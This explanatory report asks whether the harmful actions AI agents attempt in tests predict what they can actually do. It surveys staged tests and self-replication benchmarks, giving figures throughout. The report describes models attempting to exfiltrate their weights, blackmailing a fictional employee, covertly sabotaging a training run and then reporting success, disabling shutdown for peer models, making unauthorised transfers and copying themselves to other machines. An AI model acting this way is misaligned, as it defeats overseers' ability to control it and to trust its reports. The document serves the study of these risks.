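# Do harmful actions attempted in AI tests predict the ability to complete them?

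## What separates an attempt from a completed harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can write files, run programs, search a network or send email, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. The companies that build these agents, and a few government institutes, test them for harmful behaviour. Some tests measure what harm an agent will attempt when it has the chance, and others measure what harm it can complete when told to. How well the attempts predict the ability to complete them is an open question, and much of the public worry about AI depends on the answer.

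In May 2025 Anthropic published test results for its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one scenario the model found evidence that the company was about to retrain it for weapons work on behalf of Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. It had a command line and a ready-made backup tool, which it ran with an outside server as the destination. The tool's output listed nine "weight files" as found and sent. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a model. Anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run it.) The model then wrote in a log that it had done this to preserve a version without military training.

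Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 try to send its weights to an outside server in only a few instances, generally when the coming retraining was clearly and extremely harmful and the server belonged to people who could handle such a case safely. The scenario was fictional, no real weights were moved, and Anthropic conceded that the planted evidence was barely plausible. The test shows that the model would sometimes type the command under that pressure and with the tool at hand, but not that it could have found its real weights, got past the controls around them, moved them out unnoticed or run them anywhere afterwards. Anthropic wrote that its security would be more than sufficient against a real incident of this kind. That may well be right, but it is the company's judgement of its own defences, which the test did not examine.

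The same gap appeared a year later with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, which got far enough out of its test computer to send a researcher an unexpected email. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's weights were on a separate system and that the model showed no ability to reach them, which it would need to do to operate independently of the company. Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its own increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

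### The terms

An attempt is an action that would advance a harmful outcome if the setting were real, whether or not it works. Running the backup tool was an attempt. A completion is the harmful outcome itself, which in that case would have been real weights on a server outside Anthropic's control.

Under stated conditions, propensity is how often a model makes harmful attempts, and capability is how often it completes a task when it tries. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) similarly distinguishes what models can do from what they tend to choose. Its benchmark gives agents office-like computer tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. A program records separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut, since an agent can do either without the other.

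A propensity figure applies only to one model, in one set-up, at one date. In *Instrumental Choices*, ten models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, but blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Other set-ups produce far higher figures. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model will protect another model from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. When another team repeated some of the tests for *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 points. The original researchers then re-ran that model in their own unchanged set-up and also got different numbers. The replicators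 suspect that Google had changed something behind the interface.

Capability figures also need careful interpretation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that results for agents may depend heavily on the tools, memory and surrounding software that testers supply.

Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly. Exfiltration is moving data, such as a model's weights, out of the system that is meant to hold it. In one of the tests by Potter and colleagues, for example, the job was to delete files from a server, and the agent could exfiltrate another model's weights by stashing them on a different machine. Persistence is keeping access to a system, or keeping a copy running on it, over time. An agent that tampers with shutdown controls so that its virtual machine stays usable past its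 end date is going for persistence, and one of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* offers exactly that shortcut. (Some sources also call it persistence when a model keeps trying at a blocked task. "Perseverance" is a better word for that.)

Sabotage is deliberately damaging or corrupting a system, a product or a piece of work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for it by having models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where sabotage would mean damaging the safety research they were meant to help with. Autonomous replication requires the most of an agent, because it has to obtain resources, copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. An agent would be replicating autonomously if it broke into a rented server, installed its own weights there and started a copy that went on to do the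 same elsewhere.

### Five stages from opportunity to lasting harm

An agent that finds a tempting file must complete several steps before a copy is at large, and it can fail at any of them. These steps fall into five stages.

1. The agent notices an opportunity. It opens the folder that holds the weights, or remarks in its reasoning that the backup tool can reach an outside server.
2. It decides to act, although it could have left the opportunity alone.
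3. It takes a first step, such as running the copy command. With this it has made an attempt.
4. It completes the whole chain. The real weights arrive, or, in the case of replication, a working copy starts up on the new machine.
5. The effect lasts despite defenders. People look for the copy and try to remove it, and it is still running afterwards.

An agent can reach stage three much more often than stage four, even when it has been told to complete the task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) to copy itself to another computer. Excluding the runs in which it refused, the model took full control of the target machine in 64% of runs and produced a working copy of itself in 19%. Counting every takeover as a completed harm would overstate the completion rate more than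 threefold.

Stage five is easy to forget because most tests end at completion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts failures of control by severity and by how hard the consequences are to interrupt. Under this scheme, a severe failure is "bounded" loss of control if people can still halt it and "strict" if it is hard to interrupt. A rogue copy that administrators find and switch off the same afternoon is therefore at most bounded loss of control, however impressive the break-in that preceded it.

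Each kind of test covers only some of the stages. A staged test, in which the testers invent the opportunity and the harmful action has no real effect, can show stages one to three. Any success it appears to show at stage four is only a message the testers wrote. Replication tests and cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) can show stages three and four, but the experimenter usually orders the attack, so they provide little evidence about whether the agent would have chosen it. They reach stage five only if someone plays the defender. Tests on real software include flaws that nobody planted, but they still run on machines the testers control. The incidents of 2026, in which agents under test acted on real targets, are the only evidence involving real defences, but they are single events and cannot be used to estimate a rate.

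*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats demonstrations of replication or shutdown resistance as early evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems can cause full loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way back. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings, because loss of control requires both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them.

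Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of such behaviours and found none with high external validity, meaning a strong basis for expecting the result to hold in real deployment. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so its picture of what models can do is already dated, but its argument about method is less dated. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to get evidence with high external validity for the most dangerous behaviours. The only fully realistic test of whether a model can escape is to let it try on the open internet, which nobody should do. The evidence is therefore missing partly because researchers can't responsibly collect it, and its absence shouldn't be taken as reassurance.

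### What "intent" can mean

An action alone cannot show whether a model that "tried to escape" meant to. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, points out that many motivations can lead to the same action, and that what looks like scheming may be confusion. In another scenario from the Claude Opus 4 results, the prompt said that the model had already copied its weights out of the company and should continue setting itself up, and it generally did. This looks like an escape in progress, but Anthropic interpreted it as excessive deference, because the model was doing what its user asked and the user was an earlier instance of itself.

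"Intent" can therefore safely refer only to the choice the agent made among its options and the reasoning it wrote down, both of which a reader can check in the transcript. The verbs "notices" and "decides" in the five stages have the same restricted meaning and make no claim about inner states. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise use their label for the type of action without attributing a cause. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, gives the general reason: scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice they study behaviour.

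A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of why it acted. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's reasoning was broadly consistent with its actions but often omitted important information that influenced them. Written reasoning can still make some explanations less likely. For *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, the replicators used a language model to classify the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included both a recognition that the action conflicted with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. It is therefore unlikely that the model simply misread the task. The replicators rightly declined to name a cause, because the written justification may not have been what produced the action.

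### Sandboxes and safeguards

Evaluators normally run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can act while people watch. The model typically runs elsewhere. It writes a command as text, a program passes the command to the sandbox, and the sandbox runs it and returns the result as text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it executes tool actions this way to limit a model's access to external systems. An agent can delete every file in a well-built sandbox without harming anyone, and if it searches there for its own weights, it will find whatever substitute the testers provided.

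Isolation is rarely perfect, and information gets through more easily than actions do. UK AISI asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out what it could about its surroundings, and at first blocked all outside network access except the internal links to the language models. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the research going on around it. An agent that can learn this much can presumably also guess that it is in a test. Some frontier models already recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes any measure of propensity less reliable.

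Safeguards also make capability harder to measure. Developers usually train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen requests before the model answers. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, as does a model that cannot do it. To distinguish refusal from inability, testers often run capability tests without the public product's filters. Developers may also train a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals.

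Anthropic's June 2026 releases show how much safeguards can change a model's test results. Claude Fable 5 is the public, safeguarded version of Claude Mythos 5. Its filters detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card. Mythos 5 scores far higher than both on tests of skills such as exploit development. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

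A success rate measured with safeguards off is the better guide to what a model could do if the protections failed or someone removed them. It overstates what an ordinary user can get from the public product. It also doesn't indicate how often the released model would attempt a harmful action unasked, because the testers removed the model's tendency to refuse along with other safeguards. An attempt rate and a success rate reported under the same model's name may come from different versions of it, which is worth checking.

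## Staged tests: what models try when harm is only simulated

In a staged test, researchers write a scenario in which an agent has a job to do and give it simulated tools. A tool for transferring money might return a message confirming the transfer, although no money moved. The researchers make the harmful option attractive, for example with a deadline, a threat to switch the agent off, or an approved method that keeps failing. They also set a rule for what counts as taking that option. When a single tool call decides it, a program can do the scoring. In longer, more open-ended scenarios, a second language model judges the transcript. By late 2024, researchers were running such tests in which copying a file stood for copying a model's weights.

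Simulating harm lets researchers offer an agent a dangerous capability without hurting anyone. But it also removes much of what would make the real act difficult, and some test designs remove far more than others.

### One forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve models on 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation". Each scenario is run under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

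In every task, the agent has two tools that could finish the job. The system prompt forbids one and describes the harm it would do. To use the approved tool, the agent must first collect information with several other tools, and even a correct call always returns an error. The prompt attributes the error to the software behind the tool rather than the agent's call, so there is nothing to debug. The forbidden tool needs no inputs and works at once.

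The agent then receives up to twelve messages in a run, each more pressing than the last. The first are automated notices, and later ones come from more senior people, up to board members. The messages in a run might concern a deadline, money, shrinking computing resources, an offer of more authority, a threat to replace the agent, or a hint that nobody is checking. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through the last round without calling it. If the agent declares that it cannot finish the job safely, it still receives the next message.

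A model's score is the share of tasks in which it called the forbidden tool at any point. The average score was 18.6% before any message and 46.9% with the full sequence. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings about it in place, the average rose to 64.2%.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name | Self-proliferation tasks, full pressure |
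|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% | 52.8% |

Newer models have long since replaced these, so the spread between them is now more informative than any single row.

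*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), a summary for general readers, reports that models chose the harmful option in nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios. The figure is correct but cumulative, so an agent that gives in only at the twelfth message counts the same as one that uses the harmful tool immediately. In slightly more than half of the scenarios, models did not choose the harmful option even after twelve rounds of pressure, although the approved route never works.

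Only 26 of the 199 scenarios behind the self-proliferation column are about an agent making a complete copy of itself. The others cover such things as acquiring resources, dominating other agents and avoiding detection, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90.5% in that column is not a rate of attempted self-copying.

A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Sehwag and colleagues print in abridged form, illustrates how little the agent has to do. The model played a cryptography specialist completing a security audit. It made several calls to collect information and tried the approved tool several times, getting an error each time. An early message gave it about seven weeks and put the chance of detecting unauthorised actions at 60%, while a later one gave it 96 hours and put the chance at about 9%. The model wrote that the short-term pressure was overwhelming, then made a single call, with no inputs to fill in, to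 the forbidden tool, whose name indicated that it would clear the audit's warning flags.

To change audit records on a real system, the agent would have needed the authority to do so or a way to get it. It would also have had to find the records and work out which ones mattered, then make a change that matched the records held by other systems and people and held up when someone next checked. The test supplied all of this with the tool, so the agent only had to choose whether to use it. When the forbidden tool copies the agent itself, the simulated call leaves out even more, because a real copy needs a computer to run on and someone to pay for it. According to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, even experiments in which models really copy themselves often leave out persistence and the funding of computing power.

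The observation thus stops at stage three, the first step, because the test contains no later steps. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that models often choose high-risk tools under pressure "despite lacking the capability to execute such actions unaided". By their account, then, models can have high attempt rates even when they lack the ability to complete the actions.

### Office chores with a shortcut

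Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid most of the dramatic staging. The agent gets a routine task, such as keeping a team's cloud services within budget, getting a computing job into a queue before a deadline, or continuing a software rollout that runs into a maintenance freeze. In the standard version, the agent comes across a shortcut among the files and tools, along with the policy that forbids it. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut. Each of the seven tasks has eight versions, built so that comparing two of them isolates one factor. Each of the ten models ran every version of every task three times, for a total of 168 runs per model.

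Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

How often models took the shortcut depended on whether it was useful. Blocking the approved route raised the count from 4 of 210 runs to 37. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut was useless for the job than if it was useful. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding existential language lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

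In two runs of the budget task, the agent had done everything the rules allowed and was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall, explained that a transfer from another team needed the finance department's approval, and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved the credits from the other team's account and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

A small follow-up on the two Gemini models suggests that agents often take a shortcut because they have no acceptable way to stop. With the approved route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks with the most violations. When the researchers added an official way to report that the job was stuck, and counted such a report as finishing the task, the number fell to 4 of 18. A plain reminder of the rules reduced it just as much.

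In this benchmark the tools do work inside the sandbox. Agents can move credits from one account to another, and doing so takes some skill. But the credits are invented, so for real-world harm the observation still stops at stage three. Even inside the sandbox, attempts did not always succeed. In the version with the blocked route, agents completed only about 12% of the tasks, so at least a dozen of the 37 shortcuts did not complete the task by the scorer's standard.

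### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments are the best-known staged tests, mainly because of one scenario. An AI with access to a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Models from across the industry sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Other scenarios in the series involved corporate espionage and murder.

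In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisited these experiments to find out what caused the behaviour and how to train it away. They used three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could not pursue their assigned goal if they were shut down. In one transcript, the model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, called the matter "an ethical gray area", and put its directive first.

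Here too the observation stops at stage three, but what remains unknown is how a person would react. Any current model can easily write a threatening email, and the agent then only has to send it. The blackmail would succeed only if Kyle gave in, and Kyle was fictional. An attempt at blackmail therefore comes close to demonstrating the ability it needs, whereas for an agent that tries to copy its weights, nearly all the difficulty comes after the attempt. A single "rate of harmful behaviour" that pools such cases is not much use for judging what a model could accomplish.

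### Whether the model thinks it is a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. In their review of earlier work, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that manipulating evaluation awareness affected how models behaved in the 2025 agentic misalignment experiments.

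In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the sequel to those experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff wanted to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's earlier messages showed that it had objected and that the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one trial it replaced the training data with zeros, so that the training changed nothing of substance, and then reported success. It admitted the swap only when the project lead asked direct questions.

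Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of those 20 trials that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 trials and in 4 of the other 8. We would expect a wider gap if suspicion of a test drove the sabotage, but 20 trials could miss a fairly large effect. Lynch and colleagues also find it striking that the only model that repeatedly sabotaged in secret was the one that most often mentioned a possible test, and they can't rule out that both behaviours come from recognising the scenario.

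In the office chores, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found open suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts. The agent did not take the shortcut in ten of those, but about 95% of all runs were also free of shortcuts, so this doesn't show that suspicion kept agents honest.

PropensityBench offers an indirect check, since one of its six pressures is telling the agent that oversight is weak and detection unlikely. The average rate under that pressure was 48.2%, similar to the averages for the other five, which ranged from 42.8% to 49.0% and included a shortage of money. Perhaps fear of being caught was not what held the models back, or perhaps they didn't believe the messages.

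All of these counts depend on what the model writes down, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The mentions themselves can also be hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues measured how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing unprompted, and found that the rate varied across research activities and motivations with no clear trend. Recognising a test does not guarantee restraint either. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces a real incident, reports that OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation during the original incident.

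The other approach is to make the test harder to recognise. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method that continues a real working session from its record. A judge compares the continued session with a genuine one and picks the one that looks more real. Ten of the 30 genuine sessions include misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify the continued session by misbehaviour alone. The researchers then check whether the continued session fools the judge less often than the session it came from, which is a sensible measure of whether the test has reduced realism. However, the agent being tested may still recognise the test even when the judge does not.

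### Playing a part, and unclear rules

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude more or less took the blackmail scenario, with its affair, secret wipe and ultimatum, as the opening of a dramatic story. Because it had too little safety training for work with tools, they suggest, it fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories. They tested this idea by changing the AI's name. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story was not called Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was. They also trained models on invented stories in which AIs behave well, none specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

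So role-play probably explains a good part of the 2025 results, but the behaviour can still do harm, because an agent with working tools sends the email whether it "meant" to or was playing a villain. If role-play is part of the cause, the behaviour should be less common outside tests, since few real inboxes contain a plot. The office chores are better evidence of how common it would be. They have almost no plot, and dramatic wording did not raise the rate, yet some models still broke the rules. The much lower rate in the office chores fits the role-play explanation, but the models were also newer and the forbidden acts milder, so we can't attribute the whole difference to realism.

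Unclear instructions may also affect test results. Earlier studies reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. Later analysis, cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, indicated that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. In their own benchmark, replacing a clear prohibition with vague policy language raised the shortcut rate by 4.8 points.

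Ambiguity doesn't explain all of these results. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. A review of the office-run transcripts confirmed 83 shortcuts, and in 69 of them the agent had opened the policy, or another document that set out the limits, before it acted. This doesn't show that the agents understood what they had opened.

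One experiment by Lynch and colleagues helps separate the effect of loose instructions from the effect of a model's objection to the consequences. They asked Claude models to label whether another Claude model, which had refused an order on ethical grounds, had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "no", but the prompt said that transcripts labeled "no" would be used to train the refusals out of future models. Under a loose definition of following instructions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Under a stricter definition, which counted any refusal as not following instructions, the figure fell to 6.7%, though in three-quarters of calls the model gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to. When the researchers kept the loose definition but reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would lead to the training, errors fell to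 16.7%. The model therefore mislabeled transcripts mainly when the definition was loose and the correct label would have had an effect it objected to.

### Scenarios chosen because they provoke

Researchers who look for bad behaviour keep the scenarios that produce it. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the details to the models they were working with, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking. Another model may have a low figure only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it misbehave. PropensityBench provokes the model in every task, because the approved tool never works.

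Tailoring does not fully explain the results either. Lynch and colleagues developed the laboratory scenario largely by testing it on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini sabotaged covertly in 11 of 20 trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 and never covertly. Among the other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, in a single trial, so the scenario evidently does not push every model into secret sabotage.

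Deliberately searching for failures is the right way to find out what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often the test conditions occur in real use. None of these studies measures how often real agents meet a blocked route, a forbidden tool that works, and a boss who keeps insisting, which we would need to know to turn an attempt rate into a forecast.

### What a high or a low rate supports

A high attempt rate supports the claim that this model, in this set-up, will choose a harmful option when one is available. That is enough reason not to give the model a working tool with the same effect, and to monitor agents built from it more closely. But the rate provides very little evidence about whether the model could cause the same harm without the tool. Qwen 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, chose the forbidden tool in 77.2% of the self-proliferation tasks, but this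 is no reason to conclude that it is close to spreading across the internet. Across the twelve models, the overall score had almost no correlation with general ability.

A low observed rate is hard to use, partly because the true rate could be much higher. If a model shows no covert sabotage in 20 trials, its true rate in that scenario could be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 168 office runs, which lowers the upper limit to about 2% for that mix of tasks, or 20 violations per thousand jobs.

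How a model came to score low also matters. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. They got equally low scores from an experimental model by training it instead on conversations in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, and that model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The original test alone would not have shown a difference between the two approaches.

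A low rate of harmful attempts also doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability. GPT-5.5 had a tool to transfer the 500 credits but didn't use it, so inability doesn't explain its clean record. None of these tests measured how far it would get if someone ordered it to break into a network or copy itself.

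## Tests of autonomous replication

In replication tests, researchers tell an agent to copy itself, or to do one of the tasks that copying itself would require, and then check how far it got. The scores are hard to compare because researchers have defined "successful replication" in quite different ways since the first tests in 2023.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, built four agents from early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) assessed how close these agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". They define an agent as having this ability to the extent that it can make money, use it to get computing power, install its own weights and software on new machines, and try another approach when one fails. They deliberately left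 out the ability to steal its own weights, so that the threshold would still be useful if somebody had already leaked them.

Each agent tried 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. A person compared each outcome with written criteria and marked it complete, partly complete or not complete. Agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs, all on four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call, and looking things up on BBC News and on Wikipedia. No agent got the open-source model running. One agent was told to make sure its own program always restarted after a failure. It typed a command that would have killed the program if the program had been running on that machine.

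In METR's tests, the agents browsed real websites and had a real cloud account, but a person stepped in when an action could affect somebody, for instance by intercepting an email and writing a simulated reply. People also replaced refusals with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan.

Google modeled its own tests of "self-proliferation" on METR's work. The tasks involved acquiring resources and self-improvement. In *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, Google stated that agents built on these models were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks.

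A year later, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two weaker models could already replicate. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, counted a trial as a success if the agent, without human help, started a second agent that had the same functions, ran separately from the first and stayed alive afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. (With so few trials, Llama's true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.)

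The agents made real copies of themselves, and making one could take more than 30 steps. In three trials, Llama failed to find a way to do it. In one of the failures, it did not account for a running copy needing its own language model.

But the researchers started the agent in the folder that held its code and weights, on a computer powerful enough to run two copies at once, and told it to replicate itself "on the local device". It didn't have to get past any security, reach another machine or pay anyone. In some earlier trials the agent did copy itself to a second computer on a local network, but the researchers had supplied that computer too.

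Pan and colleagues also described a case in which an agent replicated to avoid being shut down. The researchers had added code that caught the shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate first, and the agent followed that order. If the "red line" in the paper's title means an AI system that spreads without anyone's help, these trials fell far short of it. They do show that by late 2024 a freely available model could start a working copy of itself when everything it needed was already in place.

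### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke the problem into parts. Its benchmark, which it summarised in AISI's *RepliBench*, came from a modified form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with a failure and works back to everything that would have to happen first. For an agent to replicate in the wild, AISI reasoned, it would have to do four things:

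- obtain its own weights from wherever they are held
- obtain money or computing power
- install itself on new machines
- keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control.

AISI divided these four domains into 20 families containing 86 tasks in all. In one family, the agent must sign up for a cloud computing account. In another, it must move a set of weights to a different server, past security measures that vary in strength. In a third, called Recursive Replication, it must install a copy of itself on a network of machines, and that copy must then do the same.

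All the tests ran in a sandbox, and AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible. For example, it simulated the email and text messages that confirmed the new cloud account. AISI scored each family separately and never asked an agent to go through all four domains in one run.

The results cover five leading models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, or in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variant of each. Models did well where the task had a clear interface, such as choosing a suitable server on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All five models failed the identity check that financial companies run on new customers, although AISI expected that to change soon because better image generators had come out since the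 test. The models also had trouble getting model weights past the more realistic defences and setting up a copy from scratch that would keep running reliably.

The 50% is a pass@10 score, meaning the chance that at least one of ten tries at a task succeeds, so it's much less demanding than it sounds. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its tries can pass the 50% mark. If the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.93^10, or about 0.48, so the chance of at least one success is about 52%.

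The true success rate per try may be much higher than 7%. If an agent always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the other half, its average pass@10 and its success rate per try are both 50%. An agent that succeeds on 7% of tries at every task would have about the same pass@10, but it would be far less dependable on the tasks the first agent can solve.

Whether ten tries is the right number depends on the consequences of a failure. An agent trying to start a copy on a machine it already controls can keep trying until it succeeds once. If it is trying to move weights out of a guarded system, the first failure may set off an alarm, in which case the relevant measure is the success rate on a single try.

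AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks RepliBench results for models released up to October 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten repeats of each task, so 60% represents much stronger performance than it would have in the original results, which were pass@10 scores.

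The strongest models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying installed. AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several such steps in a row without being noticed. (Even good odds at each step can multiply out to poor odds for the whole chain.)

When AISI released RepliBench, it cited research in which models had tried to disable oversight or exfiltrate themselves, and suggested that the main barrier to this happening outside tests may be models' capabilities more than their motivations. The evidence about motivation came from staged tests, so all the doubts described above apply to it. In the later report, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously.

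### End-to-end copies in 2026

RepliBench did not establish whether an agent could carry out all the parts of replication together. In May 2026 the research group Palisade tested this with real model weights and real break-ins in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent had to take over a target machine and install a language model there, along with the software to run it as an agent. A run counted as a success once the new copy responded. The break-ins were very easy, since each target had one planted flaw of low difficulty and no further defences.

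Models often refused the order, and Palisade left those runs out of its success rates. The table also gives the success rate over all runs, counting refusals as failures.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
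| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate without refusals matters most for the Qwen models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The last column is closer to what would have happened if someone had given the model this order. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are equally able when refusals are excluded, but Qwen is nearly twice as likely to produce a copy according to the last column.

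In Anthropic's fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 ran a backup tool to save its weights from military retraining. In this test, when instructed to replicate using weakly defended targets, it produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs. The tasks differ, but this is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of attempt and ability in the public record. It suggests that in May 2025 the model would have had little chance of getting a copy of itself running even if it had escaped with its weights. Nine months and two versions later, the rate was 81%. An attempt that is nearly harmless because the model lacks skill can therefore become dangerous within a year, even if models make it no more often.

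Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers and have no access to their own weights, so Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install. The 81% is therefore how often Claude Opus 4.6 installed another developer's model rather than copied itself. Any further spreading would have depended on the Qwen copy, which succeeded in only 19% of the runs it didn't refuse.

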